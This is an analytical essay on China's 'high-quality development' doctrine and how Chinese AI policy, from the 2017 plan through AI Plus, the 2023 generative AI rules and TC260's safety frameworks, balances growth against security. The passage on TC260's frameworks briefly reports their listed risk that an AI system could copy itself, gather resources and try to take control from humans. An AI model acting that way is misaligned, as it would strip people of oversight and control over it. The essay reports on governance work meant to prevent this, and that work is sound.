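# China's "high-quality development" doctrine and the balance between AI growth and security

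## What "high-quality development" means and how it came to be paired with security

High-quality development (高质量发展) is the Chinese Communist Party's name for growth that comes from productivity and innovation instead of ever more labour, capital and construction. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, introduced the phrase in October 2017 at the 19th Party Congress, a meeting held every five years to set the Party's general line. Chinese policy pairs it with a second rule, "development and security", which requires officials to pursue economic growth and security together and give them equal weight. Both apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Under its 2017 AI development plan and the 2025 AI Plus programme, the government counts on AI for growth. It also regulates AI partly as a security matter, for instance in the 2023 rules on generative AI.

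### What Xi asked for in 2017

In his report to the Congress, available in English from the USC US-China Institute, Xi said the economy was moving from rapid growth to high-quality development. He called for higher total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that added labour and capital do not explain. Growth remained as high a priority as before, and he still called development "the Party's top priority in governance".

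Xi said more that December in a speech to the Party's annual economic conference, published in English as *High-Quality Economic Development* (2025). GDP, he told officials, "must not be the sole criterion" for judging their performance. For decades the Party had rated local leaders largely by the growth of the places they ran, partly for practical reasons. In *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the Center for Strategic Translation, an American project that translates and annotates Party texts, quotes the political scientists Joseph Fewsmith and Gao Xiang, who argue that a system for rating officials favours targets that are easy to count, and that GDP is much easier to count than good schools or clean air. Researchers still disagree about how far growth figures decided promotions, but Xi evidently thought they mattered enough to distort officials' behaviour.

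In the speech, Xi called instead for a fairly complete industrial system with strong innovation on the supply side, and on the demand side for products that keep up with what people want. Labour, capital, land and energy should yield more per unit. Investors, firms, workers and the government should each get a return in line with what they contribute, and the economy should avoid violent swings. He justified the change by pointing out that only about a dozen of the hundred or more middle-income economies since the 1960s had become rich, and he held that all of those had switched from expanding quantity to improving quality. He added that China must not neglect quantity, which left officials a good deal of discretion.

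Much of this came from the New Development Concept, which Xi had presented two years earlier, in 2015. It set five aims (innovative, coordinated, green, open and shared development) that officials were to put ahead of raw growth figures, as the Center for Strategic Translation's *New Development Concept* recounts. A later phrase, "new quality productive forces", dates from Xi's visit to Heilongjiang province in September 2023, according to Brookings' *Unleashing new quality productive forces*. It means advanced, technology-led production. Xi called a substantial rise in total factor productivity its "core hallmark", in remarks quoted in China Daily's *Xi stresses development of new productive forces, high-quality development* (2024).

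### Productivity as the target

That last remark fits Damien Ma's reading in *The Xi Doctrine Zeros in on “High-Quality Development” for China’s Economic Future* (2026). Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, thinks total factor productivity now matters most as a target, with GDP well behind it. His view rests on the distinction between extensive growth, which comes from deploying more workers, machines and capital, and intensive growth, which comes from using them better. A new road adds to GDP while workers are building it, and may win the local leader a promotion, even if hardly anyone drives on it afterwards. Ma calls the habit of building things to raise GDP "GDP worship".

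As evidence of the shift, Ma cites the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which China's legislature approved in March 2026. It uses the term "high-quality development" at least 50 percent more often than the previous plan. This is suggestive, but word counts are weak evidence. Howard Wang's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) warns against inferring priorities from word frequency in a single document, as many analysts did when mentions of "security" rose from 54 in the 2017 Congress report to 91 in the 2022 report. The leadership's treatment of the GDP target, which Xi had already weakened in the Fourteenth Five-Year Plan, is stronger support for Ma's view. Productivity was one item in a long list in the December 2017 speech, but by 2024 it had become the defining one, at least for "new quality productive forces". Ma's reading therefore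 probably fits the recent doctrine better than the original one.

An illustrative calculation shows why a government with this target might accept slower growth. Economists commonly break growth down like this, with weights that stand for the shares of national income going to capital and labour:

growth = productivity growth + 0.4 × capital growth + 0.6 × labour growth

Suppose the labour force does not grow. If the capital stock grows by 8% and GDP by 5%, capital accounts for 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points of GDP growth and productivity for the remaining 1.8 points, or 36%. If capital and GDP both grow by 4%, capital accounts for 1.6 points and productivity for 2.4, or 60%. By Xi's standard, the second case is better even though GDP grows more slowly.

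Productivity growth can't be observed directly. Statisticians calculate it by subtraction, so any error in the capital figures ends up in it. If the capital stock in the 5% economy had really grown by 6% and not 8%, productivity's share of growth would rise from 36% to 52%, even though the economy itself was the same. Productivity growth is also harder for a county leader to show a visiting superior than a new road is.

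In an early paper on the subject, *Study on the “high-quality development” economics*, the Chinese economist Jin Bei (2018) observed that fast growth is fairly easy to understand and measure, while high-quality development only seems simple. Part of the trouble is that economists normally use price as a proxy for quality, but higher quality often doesn't mean a higher price. A smartphone costs far less than the first mobile phones did and does far more. Jin defines high-quality development as development that better meets people's real and growing needs, which is sensible but doesn't provide a unit of measurement.

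The other way to measure high-quality development is to collect many indicators, but the result then depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each one. He Fan, Zhu He and Wen Shiyun tried this in Caixin's *‘High-Quality Development’ Becomes Benchmark of China’s Progress*, mostly with figures for 2015. China spent 2.07% of GDP on research and development, nearly twice the average for emerging economies and not far below the 2.58% of developed ones. But its people breathed air with 58 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, compared with 37.6 in emerging economies and 10.2 in developed ones.

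It would not be surprising, then, if officials kept focusing on the number that visibly changes. Xi complained about this six years after the Congress, telling the Politburo, the Party's top policy body of about two dozen members, that some leading officials went back to inefficient expansion as soon as they ran into difficulties and that others just paid lip service (Xi, 2024, *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*).

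### The 2014 formula and the word anquan

Security came into economic policy from another part of the Party's work. In April 2014, three years before the Congress, Xi asked the Party to widen its idea of national security to cover the economy and society as well as armies and borders. He was speaking to a new National Security Commission, and the speech was published as *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021). The list has since grown to 20 major fields, according to The Standard's *The Holistic View of National Security*. At its centre is political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power. The government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) calls political security the "fundamental task" and describes national security as serving high-quality development.

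The formula that joins the two goals dates from the following month. In a speech in Shanghai on 21 May 2014, Xi said that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition for development, according to Xinhua's *President Xi addresses CICA summit* (2014). Both claims are plausible. A government with a growing economy can pay for its defence and keep its citizens reasonably content, and unrest at home or a loss of supplies from abroad can stop an economy from growing. A manual that the Party sent to its committees in 2022 makes both arguments. It warns especially about "strangleholds", the points in a supply chain where a foreign government can deny Chinese firms a technology they depend on. The Center for Strategic Translation points out that Xi had earlier promoted innovation as a source of economic growth, whereas the manual treats it as a matter of survival. The Center's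 editors are unsure whether such passages give the real reasons for a policy or invoke danger to justify an existing one, because that may be the easiest way to move a reluctant bureaucracy.

This broad notion of security also has critics inside China. *Wang Jisi on The Relationship Between National Security and Other National Objectives* (2025) argues that wealth, belief, justice and freedom are national aims in their own right, and that policymakers must recognise the limits of security. Otherwise, the pursuit of security may destroy the things it is meant to protect. Wang, a prominent scholar of international relations at Peking University, first made the argument there in April 2022.

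The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "security" and "safety", and is used for both national security (国家安全) and food safety (食品安全). In Party doctrine, "security" is nearly always the right translation. In a text about AI, *anquan* may refer to hostile use of a model, politically forbidden output, or a system that fails in ways its makers did not intend, and only the context can show which is meant. "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document therefore does not necessarily refer to the technical problem of unintended failures.

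### How security gained rank

Xi's 2014 formula did not become Party policy that year. Howard Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, traced its progress in a 2022 article for the *Journal of Contemporary China*, "Security Is a Prerequisite for Development", and later updated the account in the RAND report on Party discourse. His method relies on *tifa* (提法), the fixed phrases in which Party leaders announce decisions. Officials show loyalty by repeating these phrases word for word, so when a leader floats one and the rest of the Party does not repeat it, something may be wrong.

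In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, declared that development must be the Party's top priority, and every Congress report since has included some version of this. That formula stood in Xi's way when he tried out several slogans in 2014 that put security level with development, and few people took them up. The Central Committee, the body of senior officials that meets about once a year to approve major policy, kept development first in its 2015 communiqué, as did the planners who wrote the Thirteenth Five-Year Plan in 2016. Even Xi's own 2017 Congress report puts the call to "ensure both development and security" in the paragraph on national security, far from the chapter on the economy.

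The change came in October 2020, when the Central Committee endorsed an "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全) while preparing the next five-year plan. Howard Wang counted 40 references to that exact phrase in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. Because these counts cover the whole press, they show officials and editors picking up a signal, and the objection to counting words in one document doesn't apply. The Fourteenth Five-Year Plan, published in March 2021, was the first to give the phrase its own section, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought*.

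The reason it took six years is less certain. Howard Wang infers quiet resistance from other leaders, but admits that an analyst in 2014 could not have known this, because the lack of a response stands out only after one comes. The other leaders could also have been indifferent. The Center's editors suggest that two things eventually helped Xi. He had more time to replace other leaders' protégés with his own people, and a trade war with the United States and slowing growth at home may have persuaded officials who cared mainly about development that trade and investment would no longer be enough. The security services also had something to gain. Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, celebrated the new line in the *People's Daily* on the last day of 2020 and called for building security work into the sectors of national development, which would give his ministry more say over them.

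One author in the China Leadership Monitor argues that security now takes precedence over development, citing Xi's 2016 statement that national security is the "top priority" (头等大事) and similar language in a 2021 Party resolution. The quotations are accurate but are weaker evidence than they seem, because Xi had already told the Party to make security its top priority in the April 2014 speech, at a time when the Party's main economic documents still put development first. The two labels have coexisted for years, and Xi again called development the "first priority" (第一要务) in his 2022 Congress report. Howard Wang concludes that security rose to parity with development without making growth a lower priority.

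More recent texts mostly support this. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, made "development is the hard truth" (发展才是硬道理) the motto of the reform era in 1992. In February 2025 Xi told the Politburo that development and security are both hard truths (Takshashila Institution, *High Politics in China*, 2026). *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), by Chen Yixin, the current minister of state security, lists the pairing among the principles that the Party has laid down for the economy through 2030. It calls development the first priority and security the top priority in the same sentence. Since even the head of the security service does not rank security above development in print, the official position is very likely still that the two are equal.

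Development and security formally have equal status, but that does not settle what officials should do when a measure that helps growth also carries a risk. The agencies that write the plans and rules decide that, and three matter most for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central economic planning agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and of AI services open to the public. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes AI security standards and frameworks.

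## AI as a source of growth: from the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, three months before Xi introduced high-quality development at the Party Congress. The plan therefore can't be a product of the doctrine, though it anticipates much of it. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) describes AI as a "new engine of economic development" that would raise productivity and change the structure of the economy. The plan aimed to make AI the main force behind industrial upgrading by 2025. It also acknowledged that China lacked original results in basic theory and lagged in high-end chips, the kind of weakness that Party texts would later call a stranglehold.

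### What the 2017 plan asked for

The plan has three stages, each with a target for the size of the "core" AI industry and a larger target for related industries.

| By | Aim for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
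| 2030 | China is the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

These numbers sit awkwardly with the doctrine that followed. An industry can reach any size in yuan without using its workers or capital well.

One of the plan's four basic principles is "Open-Source and Open", which calls for companies, universities and research institutes to share results and innovate together, and for military and civilian researchers to exchange their work. *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, by the plan's translators (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), predicted that this would lead to shared data libraries and cloud platforms. The principle was mostly about pooling research. In 2025, the State Council extended it to AI models themselves.

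Security is prominent in the plan. It warned that AI could disrupt employment, violate privacy and unsettle both the law and international relations, and it called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. By 2025 China was to have its first AI laws and ethical norms, along with the ability to assess and control AI security. Supervision would cover the whole process from the design of an algorithm to its use, with heavier penalties for abusing data. The plan also treated AI as a security tool. AI was meant to detect changes in group psychology early enough for the government to act on them, and the plan called it irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. The plan thus already promoted both growth and security, but it gave no guidance on which should take priority if they conflicted.

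Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, compared the document to a child's list for Santa and said it was "not a moonshot", because it had dozens of aims and little on how to reach them besides spending money. His colleagues Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought a declining Ministry of Science and Technology was using it to try to stay relevant. They doubted that government scientists would lead the field when private companies had the data and could pay for the talent. This doubt was largely justified. DeepSeek, which became famous worldwide in early 2025 for its cheap and powerful model, is a private start-up.

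### Whether China met the targets

The industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). This is three times the 2017 plan's target for 2025 and already above its target for 2030. *A vision for AI development* (Yan, 2026) gives the more cautious figure of "more than 1 trillion yuan".

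The definition of "core industry" seems to have varied. The passage of the 2017 plan that sets the targets doesn't define it, and later figures can't all use the same definition. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) attributes the 1.2 trillion estimate to CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, and reports growth of 40% in a year, which implies about 860 billion yuan for 2024. But Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) puts the capital's core industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and calls this half the national total, which would then be only about 700 billion. Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026) says Zhejiang province reported core AI revenue of about 680 billion yuan for 2025 after growth of more than 20%, which implies roughly 550 billion for 2024. Together, Beijing and Zhejiang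 come to about 900 billion yuan for 2024, more than either estimate for the whole country.

The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a second institute under the same ministry, gives a far higher figure. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma Si, 2026) reports that CCID estimates revenue in the "AI core sector" at 2.0 trillion yuan in 2023 and 4.77 trillion in 2025. Three months earlier, CCID Think Tank's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026) had repeated the ministry's figure of just over 900 billion yuan as of September 2025. Adding up companies' revenue also inflates the total. If a chip maker sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, the price of the chip is counted at least twice.

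China almost certainly passed the 400 billion target, since even the lowest of these estimates is well above it. Whether it reached the 2030 target five years early depends on whose definition one uses.

### How AI Plus should raise productivity

The 2017 plan mainly aimed to build an AI industry, while AI Plus aims to get everyone else to use that industry's products. The State Council set out the programme in August 2025 in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), available in English from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The NDRC coordinates the programme, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation.

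Ministries turn the central targets into plans for their own sectors. The plan for manufacturing calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises and for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere* reports that Li called AI in manufacturing a mandatory goal. Provinces and cities then write their own plans. Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official responsible for high technology, told reporters that the money would come from the central budget, local government bonds and existing subsidies for new equipment, according to China Daily (2025). The NDRC also issues vouchers that help firms pay for computing power, the South China Morning Post reports.

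State-owned firms and government offices matter as early customers. The agency that supervises the largest state firms runs its own "AI+" campaign, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) credits the campaign with faster adoption and progress in sharing data. The State Council also wants to use government procurement and to be more tolerant of failed trials. This approach makes sense because the state can instruct a power company it owns to buy an unproven system, which gives the supplier revenue and experience before private customers are willing to take the risk.

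Whether any of this raises productivity depends on how factories and offices use AI. Predictive maintenance is probably the clearest case. A model uses sensor readings to predict which machines are about to break down, and the factory repairs them before they stop the line. The same machines and workers then produce more, which is the intensive growth that the doctrine promotes. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025) reports that carmakers have cut equipment failures by 20% this way.

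In offices, AI mostly saves time. Yan describes an AI system at Semir, a clothing brand, that draws a garment in 30 seconds, which used to take designers several days. At a county hospital in Shandong, doctors who use AI devices miss fewer lung nodules. This improves quality but may hardly show up in GDP because, as Jin Bei said, better quality often doesn't mean a higher price.

### The adoption targets and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

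The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The text doesn't specify what these are percentages of. It lists AI phones, computers, cars and wearables as smart devices, so consumers replacing their old phones could bring China much closer to the targets. Commentators often describe the 2030 target as putting AI into 90% of the economy, which would be a different and much harder goal.

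Actual use in industry is much lower. By the end of 2025, just over 30% of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, Li said (China Daily, 2026). Even this figure doesn't distinguish between a factory that runs its production line with AI and one that uses a chatbot to answer customers.

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan carries the programme forward to 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous one, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). The plan also has a full part on digital technology and AI. In Euclera's translation, the planners promise more computing clusters, cheaper computing for small firms and high-quality datasets for sectors such as health and energy. They want to explore "pathways towards general AI", though most of the detail concerns applications. In a chapter on regulation,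 they call for managing the risks of AI throughout its life cycle and for stronger security assessments.

Officials have set numerical targets for AI adoption and for the size of the core digital industries, but not for total factor productivity, the doctrine's actual goal. The planners say only that it should "rise steadily", and they leave it out of their table of 20 headline indicators. The table does include the core digital industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030, and labour productivity, which grew by 6.1% in 2025 and should keep growing faster than GDP. Labour productivity is a poor substitute for total factor productivity, because a company can raise output per worker simply by buying more machines, even if the machines cost more than they are worth.

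### Rewarding the wrong thing

A target like this can produce the waste that the slogan condemns. If superiors count AI projects, local leaders may start them for the same reason they built little-used roads. This has already happened with data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build them to hit digital targets, often regardless of demand.

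At a meeting on urban development in July 2025, Xi complained that new projects always seemed to involve AI, computing power or electric vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes his remarks from the *People's Daily*: "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these ..." The State Council released the AI Plus text about six weeks later.

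Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects the programme to fall short for a different reason. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) argues that most projects will stall for lack of money. He compares the programme with Internet Plus, the government's drive in the mid-2010s to bring the internet into traditional industries. Beijing signalled what it wanted, local governments and private investors supplied the capital, and enough projects succeeded to make up for the failures. But mobile payments and food delivery already worked, and companies needed capital only to expand. AI in a hospital needs months or years of development before it fits the medical workflow and the rules. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and local governments are deep in debt.

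The funding half of Singer's argument now looks weaker than the other half. Triolo points out in the DigiChina forum that several Chinese chip and model companies have listed on stock exchanges since late 2025, and that some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative firms by around 30%. Money for AI is evidently available, but it is less clear that much of it reaches the hospital that needs two years of steady work on its records system, which was Singer's stronger point.

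Officials answer the charge of duplication by saying that provinces should specialise. In August 2025 Zhang promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and projects that merely follow the crowd, according to Fortune (2025). There is some evidence of specialisation in the provincial plans to 2030, which People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) surveys. Anhui, which has a strong car industry, plans a model for connected vehicles. Henan wants to use AI at its tourist sites, and Ningxia is collecting data on wine. But a year after Xi asked his question, all 31 provinces feature AI in their plans, and 23 intend to strengthen or optimise their computing infrastructure.

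This isn't necessarily a failure, because AI is useful in most industries and every province can be expected to want it. Duplication matters more when provinces build the same data centres and models. Here the Five-Year Plan goes beyond exhortation and provides for national monitoring and scheduling of computing power, so that work can go to data centres with spare capacity. Schaefer reads this as an attempt to get more out of hardware that US export controls have made scarce. Making fuller use of existing machines raises productivity, and arguably serves the doctrine better than raising adoption rates does.

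There is much less evidence that AI has raised productivity across the economy. In August 2025 China Daily described AI's contribution to total factor productivity as "increasingly evident", but official accounts mostly give examples such as the carmakers' 20%. That figure was given without the firms' names or the cost of the systems, and fewer breakdowns are only one part of productivity. The 6.1% rise in labour productivity doesn't show how much AI contributed either.

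### Jobs as a question of stability

AI Plus may also worry officials if it succeeds. Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that success could disrupt society faster than the state can respond, especially by removing the jobs that graduates expect. The 2017 plan's drafters had named employment as the near-term risk to watch, but for years few people in Chinese AI policy seem to have thought it urgent.

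Singer's Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan tracks the change in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026). In early 2024 he asked about a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks, and they put jobs sixth. In early 2026 jobs came second, almost level with misinformation. The samples are tiny, as Sheehan says, but official documents also show growing concern about jobs. He thinks senior officials were calmer earlier because they had lived through four decades of upheaval in which people lost their jobs, found others and ended up much richer. They probably expected AI to follow the same course.

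In his account, two things changed their minds. The first was a row in Wuhan in the summer of 2024, when a taxi company complained publicly that robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu were taking drivers' livelihoods, and the complaint spread on social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking cars and cancelling them, but could find no record of it. The row seems too small to have had so much influence, but several policy insiders independently told him that it did. The second was a poor job market after the pandemic, which made further job losses more frightening. Sheehan and Singer report a rumour that the NDRC or a senior leader linked to it has commissioned a study of AI and employment.

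The response so far has been cautious. The AI Plus text calls for assessments of employment risk, and a later national standard explains how to do them, but the assessments are voluntary. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised policies on AI and jobs, and the Five-Year Plan repeats the concern. The plan's arithmetic is also awkward, because if GDP grows by 5% and output per worker by 6.1%, as in 2025, the number of workers must fall by about 1%. An ageing country can manage that through retirement, but if AI replaces people faster than they retire, the same productivity growth comes with unemployment, which the planners want to keep below 5.5% in the cities.

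Generous benefits would be one way to help workers displaced by AI, but Xi has warned against "welfarism", which he thinks breeds idleness. That leaves employers to bear more of the cost. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised, an arbitrator ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI could now do the job, since adopting AI was the company's own choice. Sheehan thinks the authorities see such rulings as a way to slow the change and gain time. This would hold back productivity, because a firm that installs AI and keeps all its workers gets little more output per worker unless it can also sell more.

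## How security is written into China's AI rules

The 2017 plan promised China's first AI laws by 2025, but Caixin noted in November 2026 that the country still had no national law devoted to AI. China does have binding rules for particular online services, most of them written by the CAC, and a much larger number of frameworks, Party decisions and speeches that place no duties on companies. Nearly all of these texts mention security, but officials can take a chatbot offline only under the binding rules.

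### The 2023 rules on generative AI

When the CAC turned to generative AI, it already had rules on recommendation algorithms, dating from March 2022, and on deepfakes, from January 2023. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace both to worries about information. An algorithm that shows people what they like may bury stories the Party wants them to read, and a deepfake can pass for real footage. Some provisions were too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". But the CAC gained a registry of algorithms and a staff experienced in dealing with AI companies from this work.

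In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. The final version, published in July, changed several clauses considerably and took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
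| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China, with an exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before launch | Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
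| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings, suspension or closure of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, with no fine |

The change on training data mattered most. Developers train large models on text from the internet, much of it wrong or contradictory, and nobody can guarantee all of it is true. Singer and Sheehan call the draft's standard "effectively impossible". Under the final text, a company can comply by showing it filters its data sensibly.

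The narrower scope also helped growth. A factory that uses a model to inspect parts, or a laboratory that trains one without releasing it, falls outside the rules, as does much of what AI Plus was later meant to promote. The missing fine matters less than it seems, because a hundred thousand yuan is trivial for a company like Baidu. Suspension is a more serious penalty, and fines under the existing cybersecurity, data and privacy laws still apply.

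The CAC relaxed the demands that companies could not meet but kept the political requirements, which the Party cared about most. Both versions require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power.

The final text also added a commitment, in Article 3, to place "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). The same phrase appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed that October and which China (2025) later submitted to a United Nations technology panel. Article 3 gives officials no way to decide between the two when they conflict. The more lenient clauses on data and scope settle some of those conflicts in favour of development.

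### Who softened the draft

Scholars and companies both pushed for changes to the draft. Researchers held roundtables and published articles proposing new wording for specific provisions, and Singer and Sheehan describe the pushback from China's AI policy community as unprecedented. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft came out, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final text reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. But the leadership had its own reasons to relent, since China's economy was weak, youth unemployment was above 20%, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. The scholars' arguments may not have been what persuaded it.

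The list of signatories suggests that economic officials had gained influence. The NDRC signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Chinese officials take the order of signatures seriously because it affects budgets and careers. Around the same time, the NDRC was promoting "consistency evaluations", which require agencies to assess how a new regulation would affect the economy, particularly business confidence, before issuing it.

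Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", using a turn of phrase common in Party circles. The idea extends the 2014 formula: if development is the foundation of security, a rule that holds back Chinese AI also makes China less secure, since the country would depend on foreign models or do without. The argument is well suited to a security-minded regulator because it justifies looser rules on security grounds. It is also a reasonable objection to a standard that no company can meet. But it could be used equally well against almost any rule that costs money, and it doesn't help decide which risks are worth a delay.

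Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023, when the rules applied for four and a half months, and 238 in 2024. The monthly rate rose only from about 14 to about 20, but the CAC was clearly not using the filing system to keep chatbots off the market. By then, TC260 had turned the rules into detailed technical requirements, which Singer and Sheehan consider highly burdensome but clearer than what came before.

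Two explanations have been offered for the relative calm of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) about chatbots. First, its specialist teams had audited the models, focusing on their answers to politically sensitive questions, and seem to have become confident that companies could control the output. Second, a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden statement about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a social media post may reach millions.

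### The Third Plenum and the Cybersecurity Law

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic direction for years ahead. Its decision called on the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in Singer and Sheehan's translation. The Chinese word for "safety" here, *anquan*, could equally be translated as "security". The clause appears in a passage on public safety, near items on food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity. A separate clause on generative AI appears in the passage on managing online content. The drafters evidently saw AI as both a public hazard and a source of unwelcome speech.

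A Plenum decision requires officials to work on an issue but gives companies no new duties. Some foreign observers hoped this one would lead to a government body to address the risks of the most advanced models, but months passed without clear signs of one. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible.

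China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment passed in October 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The new Article 20 requires the state to promote AI research and innovation, but also to enforce ethical norms, guard against risks and supervise security more closely, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, called the article mainly a policy signal and found no new binding obligations for developers.

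The wording supports Concordia's reading. The duties in Article 20 fall on the state, so a regulator could not punish a company for breaking it. The clause may still matter later because, as Legal 500 points out, it gives agencies a statutory basis for their own AI rules.

### TC260's three frameworks

TC260 publishes the most detailed official account of AI risks. It has released a new version every September since 2024, and none of the three versions is binding on companies.

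TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced it as "including frontier risks", meaning dangers from the most capable models. The framework does cover the possibility that AI could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that a future system could copy itself, gather resources and try to take control from humans. But these are a few entries in a long list, most of which concerns more familiar problems such as biased algorithms and leaked data.

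Version 2.0, from September 2025, discussed them at greater length. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. TC260 also added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap". In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang wrote that the framework should protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, whereas few Western texts on AI safety would list social stability alongside human survival.

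TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it keeps the earlier versions' structure and updates the risk categories and countermeasures. Its guiding principle, to strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable, repeats a line from a speech Xi gave two months earlier. Officials picked up the phrase quickly, much as one would expect from Howard Wang's account of Party language.

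The frameworks can gain legal force indirectly, because TC260 also writes technical standards, which regulators may require companies to meet. Sheehan and Singer therefore treat version 2.0 as a possible preview of future standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that this arrangement suits the CAC, which has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since 2023 and can keep its influence through TC260's annual updates.

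So far the standards have only partly followed the frameworks. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, who called for anticipating frontier risks. *AI Safety in China* lists more immediate priorities for the committee that year: grading AI applications by risk, assessing how well organisations manage security, chatbots that imitate people, AI agents, guardrails, and data protection. The list does not mention loss of control by name, though the work on agents may well help to prevent it.

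### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never before attended in person. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said countries should pursue innovation openly, including through open source, because AI is a new engine of growth. He said they should also be more aware of risks and keep AI "secure and controllable", and that AI should respect the diversity of civilisations. He called on governments to build a common system of global governance, with an important role for the United Nations and more help for developing countries.

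On the second point, Xi went further than most leaders do in remarks on AI. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He presumably meant American restrictions, but the advice seems inconsistent with his own very broad concept of national security.

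In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi's speech referred to "loss of control" (失控). Xi had raised the danger in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general, but the speech was his first known public mention of it as a risk of AI specifically. Readers of the official English text could easily miss the reference, because the passage on risk has only the milder phrase about human control.

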